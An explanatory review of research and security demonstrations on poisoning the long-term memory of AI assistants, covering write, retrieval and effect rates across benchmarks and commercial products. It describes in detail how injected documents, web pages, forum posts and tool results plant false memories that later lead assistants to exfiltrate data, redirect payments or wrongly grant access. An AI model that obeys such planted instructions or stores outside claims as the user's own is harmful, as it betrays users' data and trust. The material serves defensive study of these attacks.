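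Compaction writes to memory when the context window fills up or, in some products, when the session ends. The model selects what to keep, following a prompt that typically has no instruction to treat outside text differently from the user's words. In OpenClaw, the model saves the lasting record in a daily note just before compaction, not in the compaction summary.

Completing an unfamiliar task or recovering from an error can also prompt Hermes to save the steps as a skill, a procedure to follow for similar tasks. The model decides which steps to include. If the assistant took one of them because a web page recommended it, that step is saved with the rest. A bad skill can do more damage than a false fact because the assistant follows it as instructions. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. Dash and colleagues argue that it would treat a harmful step as proven if the step caused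 no error, though they did not follow a skill through many revisions.

Scheduled consolidation, which is not one of the four, most resembles compaction, because the software sets the time and the user does not have to ask for it. In OpenClaw, however, it usually moves text already in a daily note to MEMORY.md, so it is more often the second step than the first. For example, the accusation in the newsletter might enter Tuesday's note under the standing policy and reach MEMORY.md a few nights later because Hanne's questions kept leading back to it.

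| Channel | What triggers the write | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The instruction | The instruction |
| Standing policy | Anything that seems to fit the policy | The model |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model, guided by the compaction prompt |
| Experience to procedure | Signs that a task is worth repeating | The model |
| Scheduled consolidation (OpenClaw) | The time of day | Code selects notes, and the model decides how they fit existing entries |

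Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that let a stranger use the four channels. Some are in the model, which cannot reliably identify who wrote each part of its context. Others are in the prompts, whose policies are too vague to exclude anything specific. The rest are in the software, which in many systems stores whatever the model selects without checking it. The list describes assistants in the first half of 2026, and OpenClaw has since added origin labels and checks on its nightly rewrite.

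### Planted memories in OpenClaw and Hermes

The benchmark has 3,240 test cases. In each, the assistant does an ordinary task, such as reading an email or file, and the material contains something the attacker wants it to remember. After the session, a second model checks the assistant's memory for this content. If the content is there, the researchers start a new session, ask a related question and check whether the response reflects it. Both assistants ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, with their default memory settings.

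In the table, "stored" is the share of attempts in which the content reached memory. "Used later" is the share of stored entries that affected the new session.

| What the outside text contained | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to save something | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
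| An instruction that depends on the user's next reply | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated in several places | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact | Standing policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a task | Experience to procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
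| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded from start to finish, which ranged by attack from 0.5% to 9% on OpenClaw and from 26% to 71% on Hermes.

Both assistants used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes has a more permissive policy about what to save. Its memory is also small. Hermes starts condensing the contents at 2,200 characters, and outside text can easily push the memory to that length. Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of every session.

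Dash and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower rate of later use to its design, in which the assistant sees a memory only by searching for it. That is true of daily notes, but OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md into new sessions, so most of the planted text probably went into daily notes. If so, the benchmark doesn't measure a risk that consolidation adds, because promotion would move a planted line from a note the assistant has to search for into a file it reads every session.

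Nothing about the false facts looks like an attack. OpenClaw rarely stored them, but Hermes stored them in almost two-thirds of attempts. Four prompt injection detectors each caught fewer than half of the attacks that contained no explicit instruction.

In the email, Slack and web cases, the software gave the planted text to the model directly, in a block labelled as external data, and told the model to treat the block as untrusted. The rates could be too high for real use, because a real assistant might never open the page. They could also be too low, because a real assistant might not get the warning. Other models may behave differently.

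### Demonstrations on commercial products

Security researchers had planted memories in commercial assistants well before this benchmark. Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory in May 2024, within weeks of its general release. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a Google document that a user referred to in a chat could make ChatGPT save dozens of false memories at a time or delete all the existing ones. An uploaded image could also make it save memories. Web pages worked only sometimes, apparently because OpenAI had already added some protection there. ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" each time, so an attentive user could have noticed.

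OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. He then combined the false memories with a second flaw, in the ChatGPT app for Mac. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a web page planted an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server, even in new conversations. In September 2024, OpenAI closed the route through which the data left the app, but websites and documents could still write to memory.

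*OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes another attack, which could both plant memories and extract them. OpenAI had given web browsing to a separate model with no access to the user's memories, presumably to contain attacks of this kind, but Tenable says its researchers got past this separation. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when the advisory was published. It has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around dreaming, so these tests were of an earlier design.

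Unlike ChatGPT, Google's Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this restriction with an uploaded document, as he described in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025). After the user asked for a summary of the document and continued the conversation, Gemini recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It also showed a notice with a link to the saved information. Google rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact, and had not committed to a fix when the post appeared.

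Google had responded to an earlier attack much as OpenAI did. Techzine reports that Google limited Gemini's ability to display links, which closed the known route for taking data out but left the underlying injection problem unsolved. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate five types of attack on Gemini-powered assistants, including permanent memory poisoning.

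In these cases, the assistant saved the memory during the chat, where a notice could draw attention to it. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that outside text can also enter memory through a summary made after the conversation. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software inserted the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. Developers could keep these summaries for up to a year.

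In the demonstration, a user gave the assistant a link supplied by the attacker. The assistant's reply looked normal, but the page's text was part of the conversation that the model then summarised, and an instruction hidden in the page ended up in the summary. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and quietly sent the details to an outside server.

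The default summary prompt asked mainly for the user's goals and the assistant's actions. It also instructed the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, so the model had little reason to leave out the page's contents. Of the demonstrations, this one is the closest to consolidation because a separate process wrote the memory when the user was no longer involved.

Unit 42 ran the assistant without Bedrock's Guardrails, an optional filter for prompt attacks. Amazon replied that its built-in protections would deal with the problem, and Unit 42 agreed that they can mitigate this attack. Unit 42 gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the route exists but not how reliable it is. According to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, the platform is now called Bedrock Agents Classic and is closed to new customers.

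### Companies that ask to be remembered

All of these were tests by researchers, but Microsoft (2026) documented attempts by ordinary businesses. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, among them health, finance and legal services.

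The prompts were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts also included instructions to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that their makers promote as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

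This is good evidence that companies are trying, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Microsoft counted prompts but did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored anything. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

The method also falls outside the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, who assumed that the attacker cannot write in the user's name. Here the company's text arrives as the user's own message, so a provenance record might attribute the memory to the user, who clicked the button but probably never read the request.

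Many of the websites had comment sections or forums. If the attempt works and an assistant remembers one of these sites as authoritative, it may also trust what strangers post there. Microsoft presents this as a possibility, not as something it observed.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes strictly separating laboratory tests, observations of real systems, confirmed incidents and conjecture. The paper is about a much larger danger, in which an instruction lies dormant in many assistants until a later message makes them destroy data. Matsuoka found experiments for each part of such an attack, but no public record of a complete one up to 5 August 2026. The simpler kind of memory poisoning discussed here has been demonstrated repeatedly, and there have been real commercial attempts at it, but there is little information about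 their results.

### A feed that the user never reads

In the cases so far, the user had to do something, such as open a document or click a button. The heartbeat study by Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the assistant comes across a false claim on its own.

In the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026, a heartbeat ran by default in the same session as the user's conversation. Whatever the assistant read during the heartbeat stayed in that session's context. If the assistant decided that nothing needed attention, the software hid its reply from the user. A stranger's post read during the heartbeat could still be in the context when the user next wrote a message.

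The researchers considered several sources that an assistant might check in this way. They judged that attacks through email and workplace chat could do the most harm, but an attacker has to reach a particular person there. On a social site, an attacker can easily reach many assistants with one post. The researchers therefore chose Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where most members are AI agents, and used a private copy so that real agents would not see the false posts.

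The researchers tested five assistants, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with cheerful, bold, curious, wise and skeptical personas. They wrote nine misleading posts. Three recommended versions of real software packages with known security flaws, three favoured the riskier of two invented financial services, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. None of the posts contained instructions to the assistant. Another instance of Haiku judged whether the assistant later followed the bad advice without mentioning the risk.

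The first test took place within one session. When the post appeared to come from a moderator and all the comments agreed with it, the share of misleading responses ranged from 17% for the skeptical persona to 61% for the bold one. The agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's name, and an attacker can fake that agreement with a few extra accounts. Web search lowered the average share across the five personas only from 47% to 44%.

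To reach a later session, the claim had to get into long-term memory. After the heartbeat, the researchers gave each assistant some ordinary tasks and then a request to save what it had learned. The requests ranged from a casual hint to a detailed instruction to review the whole session and update MEMORY.md, and none mentioned the post. The researchers then started a new session and asked a question on the same subject.

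| Request to save | Claim saved | Misled later | Misled later, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Instruction to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

Each row's percentages are based on 45 runs, one for every combination of persona and post. Once a false claim was in memory, it usually affected the assistant's responses. After the most detailed request, the assistant saved the claim in 41 of the 45 runs and gave a misleading response in 34 of those 41.

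Web search helped more in the new session than in the original one. After the most detailed request, the share of misleading responses about the financial services fell from 73% to 20%, even though the services are fictional and a search could not have found a warning about them. Perhaps finding nothing made the assistant more cautious. For the software packages, 60% of responses were still misleading, although public security notices contain the right answer.

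These rates apply when the assistant's heartbeat leads it straight to a false post. In a more realistic test, the assistant browsed a feed in which one post in twenty was misleading. As the feed grew, OpenClaw could drop older material from the context.

| Request to save | Claim saved | Misled later | Misled later, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 8.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
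| Polite request | 17.8% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Direct instruction | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Instruction to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 28.9% | 17.8% | 11.1% |

Dilution protects the assistant, but not completely. The financial posts were the most persistent, and the assistant still saved them in 60% of runs after the most detailed request. The other figures rest on very few cases. The 17.8% is 8 of 45 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. The same uncertainty probably explains why the assistant saved fewer claims after a direct instruction than after a polite request.

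The most important result is that no false claim reached long-term memory in either test unless the user asked the assistant to save something. Because the user had to take part, the study is a less clear case of silent poisoning than it first appears. However, the request was an ordinary one, and the user could not have known what else was in the session. The attack also combines two of the channels that Dash and colleagues describe. The user's instruction triggers the write, as in the first channel, but the model decides what to write, as under a standing policy. The attacker does not trigger the write or supply an instruction.

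Unprompted writes could still happen, even though the study found none in 45 runs. The true rate could be as high as about 6%, and a heartbeat that runs every half hour runs far more than 45 times a month. The study also used only one model, and the posts never changed in response to what the assistants did, so a more determined attacker might do better.

### How an outside claim becomes the assistant's own

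When an assistant searches the web to answer a question, it usually gives its source. Suppose Hanne asks which dictation program to buy, and the assistant recommends one and links to a forum post. She can open the link and decide whether to believe the stranger who wrote it. If the assistant read the same post during a heartbeat and saved only the recommendation, it will repeat the recommendation weeks later as fact, without the link. The claim is no more reliable, but Hanne no longer sees the source that would make her doubt it. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering.

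The researchers compare this with weaknesses of human memory. People sometimes confuse what others told them with what they saw themselves. They can also keep believing a claim after forgetting that it came from an unreliable source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. The comparison is useful for describing the result, but the mechanism in an assistant is simpler: someone or something wrote a sentence to a file without recording its source.

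Laundering may lead the model to give the claim more weight, as it may with any memory, and lead the user to trust the answer more because nothing in it shows that a stranger was involved. The study supports the first effect only indirectly, since it did not compare the same claim with and without its source. It did not test the second effect because it had no human participants.

Summarising makes laundering more likely. In the example about the publisher's payment terms, the shortened note omitted Marta's name and the word "probably". A summary of a forum post can omit the author in the same way. A source reference does not necessarily solve the problem. When OpenClaw promotes an entry, it adds a reference to a line in a daily note, which the assistant wrote. If that line does not mention the forum, the entry appears to come from the assistant.

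### What the January results mean for later versions

Scheduled consolidation runs automatically, so it could save outside text to the memory file even when no one asks the assistant to save anything. The January tests did not include scheduled consolidation, so their zero results do not show that an assistant that uses it is safe.

They also cannot predict how OpenClaw will behave, because it has changed a great deal. Consolidation now skips heartbeat sessions and candidates whose recorded origin is untrusted. The heartbeat has also changed. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, from later in 2026, describes a default prompt that keeps the assistant to a short checklist. Owners who want it to review an inbox have to set up a separate job.

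According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs have replaced the heartbeat, but a new installation still gets a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes in the assistant's main conversation. Consolidation excludes material by session type, and this check shares a session with the user. Neither the migration page nor OpenClaw's description of dreaming explains how consolidation classifies the check's turns.

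The exclusion also does not cover the route that Zhang and colleagues tested. In their study, the claim reached memory because the user asked the assistant to save something, and OpenClaw's session filter does not prevent direct writes to the memory files. Suppose Hanne sets up a job that reads a forum in her main conversation, and in the evening she asks her assistant to save anything useful from the day. The assistant still has to decide whether the forum's advice is useful.

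## How often does a planted memory change what the assistant does?

Suppose the forum's advice about a dictation program does get into Hanne's memory file. It has no effect until the software gives it to the model in a later session and the model acts on it. An attack therefore has to succeed at three stages, and its overall success is a product:

**end-to-end rate = write rate × retrieval rate × effect rate**

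The write rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant stores the planted content. The retrieval and effect rates mean the same as they did for Hanne's payment line. If the three rates are 80%, 50% and 25%, the attack succeeds in 10% of attempts, although someone could truthfully report the 80% write rate in a headline.

The benchmark by Dash and colleagues shows that measuring only one stage of an attack can be misleading. OpenClaw stored the content of one attack almost four times as often as that of another, but later used the first attack's content much less often. As a result, the two attacks had nearly the same overall success rate, 9% and 8%.

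An assistant that stores planted memories less often than another can still be misled by them more often. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that its attack reached OpenClaw's memory in 73.7% of attempts and had a later success rate of 55.5%. For Claude Code, the figures were 66.9% and 81.7%. The 81.7% can't be a share of all attempts, because it is larger than the share that reached memory. If the later rates count only attempts that reached memory, the attack succeeded in about 41% of all attempts on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code.

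For this reason, *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if it passes all three stages, and uses retrieval only to diagnose where an attack fails.

### Getting the memory written

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately in *Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026. They used 700 cases, each pairing a document with a false memory. The documents included news articles, court decisions, emails and computer code, and the user asked an ordinary question about each one. In 500 cases, the behaviour goals, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, such as a favourite brand or a large debt. In the other 200, the action goals, it was about how the assistant should use its tools, for example by sending backups to an outside server.

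The researchers tested two ways of writing memories. In one, the assistant saved memories itself during the conversation. In the other, a separate memory manager, modelled on Mem0, selected what to save after the assistant replied.

| Write rate | Behaviour: assistant writes | Behaviour: separate manager | Actions: assistant writes | Actions: separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
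| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

(The paper's appendix gives DeepSeek's first figure as 82.2%. If that is right, DeepSeek is the one model for which the separate manager stored more.)

These rates describe a well-prepared attacker facing an assistant with no added defences. The researchers used an automated search to find attack text that worked with many documents and many false memories. For comparison, they also ran a simpler attack from earlier work. When the assistant wrote its own memories, this attack reached memory in fewer than 5% of behaviour cases with the two GPT models, in none with Claude, and in 62% to 79% with the other three models, so an attacker needs less effort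 against some assistants.

The separate manager is more like background consolidation, because it works after the reply and the user has no part in its decision. It also stored less. One reason is that it received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before the manager could select it. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used a different attack text for this setting.

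A consolidation process may read more than this manager did. In Unit 42's demonstration, the model that summarised the session could read the attacker's page. A process that reads whole transcripts, including tool results, can pick up a claim that the assistant never repeated, so the rates for the separate manager may be too low for such a process. They may be too high for OpenClaw's nightly run, which promotes a note only after several searches have found it.

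The choice of manager model also made a large difference. The researchers gave the same conversations to five inexpensive models acting as managers. Across all six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the rate ranged from 11.4% to 52.9%. The cautious managers often saved nothing in borderline cases.

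The table above uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five models, so its figures for the separate manager are close to a worst case. The researchers chose this model partly because it is cheap and typical of what developers might use. A developer who picks a model for background work on price alone may not realise that the choice also affects security.

### What happens in later sessions

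To test the later stages, the researchers asked each model directly to save the false memories, so that the wording would be natural, and used the saved versions in 400 new tests. If a model refused, they used another model's wording. They did not reuse the memories from successful attacks because Claude had stored so few action memories that any result for it would have been mostly noise.

Half of the later requests were related to the false memory. The behaviour tests were conversations with three to six user messages. The action tests used a simulated OpenClaw workspace with task files and a MEMORY.md containing the false memory. The retrieval rates come from a setup where another model chose the memories that seemed relevant to each request.

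| False memory | Later request | Retrieval rate, six models | Effect rate, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Actions | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Actions | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

Whether a request was related to the false memory mattered far more than which model answered it. GPT-5.4 was the least affected model on behaviour goals, but the false memory still changed 42% of its responses to related requests. None of its responses to unrelated requests changed.

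The stages are easy to confuse, even when a study separates them. The paper's introduction calls the 60–89% figure a retrieval rate, but its results show that the figure is how often the models acted on a memory already in their context.

When the software searched a pool of 40 to 60 memories and returned the five closest matches, it included the false action memory for 98% to 99% of unrelated tasks. This is probably because a rule about handling files resembles almost any request to handle files. The same search returned the false behaviour memory for only 3% to 6% of unrelated requests. With a standing memory file that fits its size limit, retrieval is always 100%, so only the write rate and the effect rate limit the attack.

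### Multiplying the rates

For GPT-5.5, behaviour goals and related requests, the separately measured rates give:

**0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50**

By this estimate, the attack succeeds about half the time. The estimate is the product of the success rates at each stage. This assumes that a memory that passes one stage is no more or less likely than others to pass the next. If the memories that are easiest to plant are also the ones the model uses most readily, the estimate will be too low.

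The researchers also ran the stages in sequence on five of the models, using the memories that the attacks had actually planted. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in all 100 cases. The software retrieved it in 95 cases, and it changed the response in 58, an end-to-end rate of 58%. The difference from 50% could be due to chance, because the effect rate alone has a margin of error of about ten points.

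The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was further off. Multiplying its separate rates gives about 40%, but the measured rate was 52%. Claude stored 72 of the 100 memories, somewhat more than its overall rate would predict. It acted on 52 of the 63 that the software retrieved, an effect rate of 82.5%, compared with 69% in the separate test. The effect rate may be higher because false memories that look harmless enough for Claude to save also look harmless enough to use.

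A model judged the responses and counted any trace of the false memory as an effect, however slight. For GPT-5.5, 54 responses showed some influence, but the false memory materially shaped only 37 of them. Counting only those 37 lowers the estimate from 50% to 34%. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on the behaviour tests (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and matched them in 97.5% of cases on the action tests.

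These are the measured end-to-end rates for related requests:

| Model | Behaviour: memories selected | Behaviour: all memories loaded | Actions: memories selected | Actions: all memories loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 53.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% |
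| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% |

The paper's main result is the range with selected memories, 41.0% to 73.9% for behaviour and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. It attributes these figures to an "external memory manager", but here that manager only chose which memories to retrieve. The paper doesn't state who wrote them, but it was almost certainly the assistant, because the write rates on behaviour goals are 100% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Claude, far above the 75.0% and 13.6% that the separate manager achieved.

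There is therefore no measured end-to-end rate for memories written by a separate process, which is the case most like consolidation. Multiplying the separate rates for behaviour goals and related requests gives rough estimates of 9% for Claude, 37% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for DeepSeek. A more cautious manager would lower these figures.

When a model selected which memories to load, the end-to-end rate for unrelated requests was at most 1% for behaviour and 5% for actions. When the software loaded all of them, as it does with a standing memory file, the maximum rose to 5% for behaviour and 11% for actions.

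Even a rate of 11% could matter over time, because each test included only one later task or conversation. If a stored memory had an independent 10% chance of affecting each task, the probability that it would affect at least one of the next 20 would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real figure is probably lower, since some memories are likely to affect many tasks and others none.

### Why plausible memories work best

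A planted memory can change what the assistant does even when the assistant fulfills the user's request. Suppose Hanne's memory file contains a false statement that copies of her finished translations go to a second address. When she asks the assistant to deliver a manuscript, it can deliver it and also send a copy to that address. The statement looks like the sort of working habit that memory is meant to record. If she asks for a recipe instead, the statement is irrelevant and the model can easily ignore it.

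Pulipaka and colleagues found that models treated invented health conditions, religious practices and money problems as real constraints and adjusted their advice to fit. The models also recommended brands that the user had supposedly preferred. The researchers call this contextual assimilation. In each case, the model used the false memory as developers train it to use a genuine one.

The memories that were hardest to plant were sometimes the most effective. When the assistant wrote its own memory, sending private data elsewhere was one of the two hardest action goals to plant in every model. But once planted, it was the one every model acted on most often, in 44% to 67% of tests. The models apparently screened instructions in documents more strictly than routines in their own memory.

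A user may not notice when a planted memory changes the assistant's work. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a correct expense summary but names the wrong company as the recipient of the money, because of a rule it picked up from an imported note. Across four combinations of assistant and model, such rules redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. On average, in 56% of later tasks, the assistant made the attacker's choice and completed the task with no sign of a problem along the way.

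These figures cover only rules that the assistant had already stored, so they show how often a stored rule affects what the assistant does but don't measure how easily rules get into memory. The earlier task also asked the assistant to adopt a working convention, which made it more natural to treat the stored rule as a real one.

### Models and the software around them

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack in *Hidden in Memory* better than the other models, and it was also the most likely to tell the user about it. In the behaviour-test cases where it wrote its own memories and saved nothing, it explicitly refused the hidden request 42% of the time. The other five models did so in no more than about 4% of such cases. They usually answered the question without mentioning that the document had tried to change their memory. Ignoring the request silently protects the memory for the moment, but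 the user doesn't learn that the document is hostile and may give it to the assistant again.

Part of the difference comes from the software. The researchers built imitations of the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and way of displaying documents, and ran three models in all of them:

| Write rate, 100 cases each | ChatGPT setup | Claude setup | Gemini setup |
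|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 stored almost everything in one setup and almost nothing in the other two. A write rate therefore depends on both the model and the software, and can't be assumed to hold for another product that uses the same model. Claude still resisted somewhat in the ChatGPT setup, where it stored 56% of action memories while the other two models stored at least 94%.

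The low rates don't prove that the Claude and Gemini setups are safe. The attack text was the same throughout and may have suited the ChatGPT setup better. The imitations also relied partly on leaked system prompts, which may differ from the ones the companies were using.

To check their laboratory imitations, the researchers tried 25 attacks in each of four real apps, choosing attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, Kimi 22 and Gemini 16. The laboratory successes were therefore not just a product of the imitations. Because the attacks were preselected for each model, the equal scores don't mean that Claude is as easy to attack as ChatGPT. The check tested only whether the apps stored the false memories, not whether they would later act on them.

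Claude's resistance also depends on the attack. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang et al., July 2026) reports end-to-end attack success rates on WhisperBench of 87.5% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. The benchmark includes only false memories that had already changed an assistant's behaviour when inserted directly.

### Newer models

All six models in *Hidden in Memory* have newer successors. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that all five memory systems it examined could still be poisoned, although the effect on later behaviour varied substantially between systems.

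## Does consolidation remove planted content or preserve it?

Suppose a false claim from a forum post has reached one of Hanne's daily notes. Consolidation could protect her. It keeps only part of the notes, so it may drop a stray remark about a dictation program, and rewriting the note may disable an instruction that depended on its exact wording. But consolidation could also help the attacker. If the note mentions the forum and the rewrite leaves that out, the line in long-term memory will look like something Hanne told the assistant herself.

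Both things can happen, to different notes or even to the same one. Consolidation reduces the harm overall only if

**share of planted content that survives × effect of a survivor < effect of the original**

Suppose a planted note changes 10% of later tasks if it stays in raw form, and 25% if consolidation rewords it as a fact about the user (the numbers are invented). Consolidation would then have to discard more than 60% of planted notes to reduce their overall effect.

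### What consolidation filters out

Two unrelated papers from 2026 are named *MemPoison*, and both contain some evidence of filtering. In one, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases with three kinds of memory. Without defences, planted content changed the later response in 63% of cases on average. It was most effective when the software stored the text in intact chunks, and less effective when the software stored summarised notes or short separate facts. A single openly harmful record succeeded in 45% of cases, while a record that looked harmless until a particular situation arose succeeded in 77%.

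The other *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for memory systems that select and rewrite what they store. Older attacks do worse against such systems because the extraction step discards part of the planted text or splits it into unconnected entries. In a test of the memory's life cycle, the new attack's planted content survived consolidation better than legitimate memories did. After 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time, while the assistant's accuracy on normal questions had fallen from 93% after 10 rounds to 81%.

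*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates for both raw and consolidated text. On cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, the attack succeeded every time when the memory held the raw outside text. It succeeded 49% of the time when the small model Qwen2.5-14B had consolidated the text first. On the researchers' own synthetic cases, consolidation lowered the rate only from 100% to 93%.

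### What the surviving text looks like

The same study also provides the best evidence that consolidation preserves planted content. Depending on which of six small models wrote the memory, 95.8% to 100% of the consolidated AgentDojo cases presented outside content as the user's own history, workflow or confirmation. In one illustration, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow, and the memory records it as the user's own. These memories kept the outside content, so omission can't explain the fall to 49%. It seems more likely that rewriting lost details the attack needed, while nearly always hiding where the content came from. The models weren't told to keep track of sources, and larger ones might do better.

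This can happen without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a study in which memory writers recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in ordinary runs. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes compaction summaries that similarly omit where information came from.

A rewrite can remove both the source of a claim and any sign of doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tried to find out which loss matters more. Kwon planted ten tentative remarks that an employee called Alice had been promoted. Mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, turned all ten into flat statements that Alice had administrator access. A system that stored the original wording stated none of them as fact.

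Kwon then gave five models different versions of the claim and had them decide on access requests. When the claim was stated flatly, each model wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing it to a user lowered this to 47% in Claude Haiku 4.5 but made almost no difference in the other four. Adding "probably" lowered it to between 0% and 40%, and adding that nobody had verified the claim lowered it to 1% or less. The models had no other evidence about Alice's access, so the experiment exaggerates how much a single memory normally counts. Still, it suggests that dropping "probably" from a memory can be worse than dropping the name of the user who made the claim. Keeping the original wording would protect Hanne from rumours, but not from an attacker who states a lie confidently.

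### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

These studies mostly look at a single rewrite. Yang and colleagues followed planted text through many memory updates in MemoryDojo, published in November 2026. The benchmark has 155 series of sessions, which the researchers call trajectories:

| Tasks | Number of series | Task sessions in each | Memory at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one area | 93 | 3–35 | Empty |
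| Mixed from four areas | 31 | 5–60 | Empty |
| The same mixed tasks | 31 | 5–60 | Filled by about 48 ordinary conversations |

The four areas come from AgentDojo. In most tests, the researchers added a planted instruction, such as to send a certain email or transfer $10, to one tool result in the first task session, then had the assistant continue with ordinary tasks. After each session, the memory system processed a record of the session, and before the next one it supplied the memories it had selected as relevant. The researchers used a model to check whether the planted text was in memory, counting paraphrases and fragments as well as exact copies.

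Three of the five memory systems are new here. A-MEM stores sessions as linked notes, Graphiti builds a network of facts, and Memora links extracted facts to the original sessions. The table gives results for the 93 single-area series, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. "Optimised" means a second model revised the planted text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs.

| Memory system | Stored | Supplied in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised |
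|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

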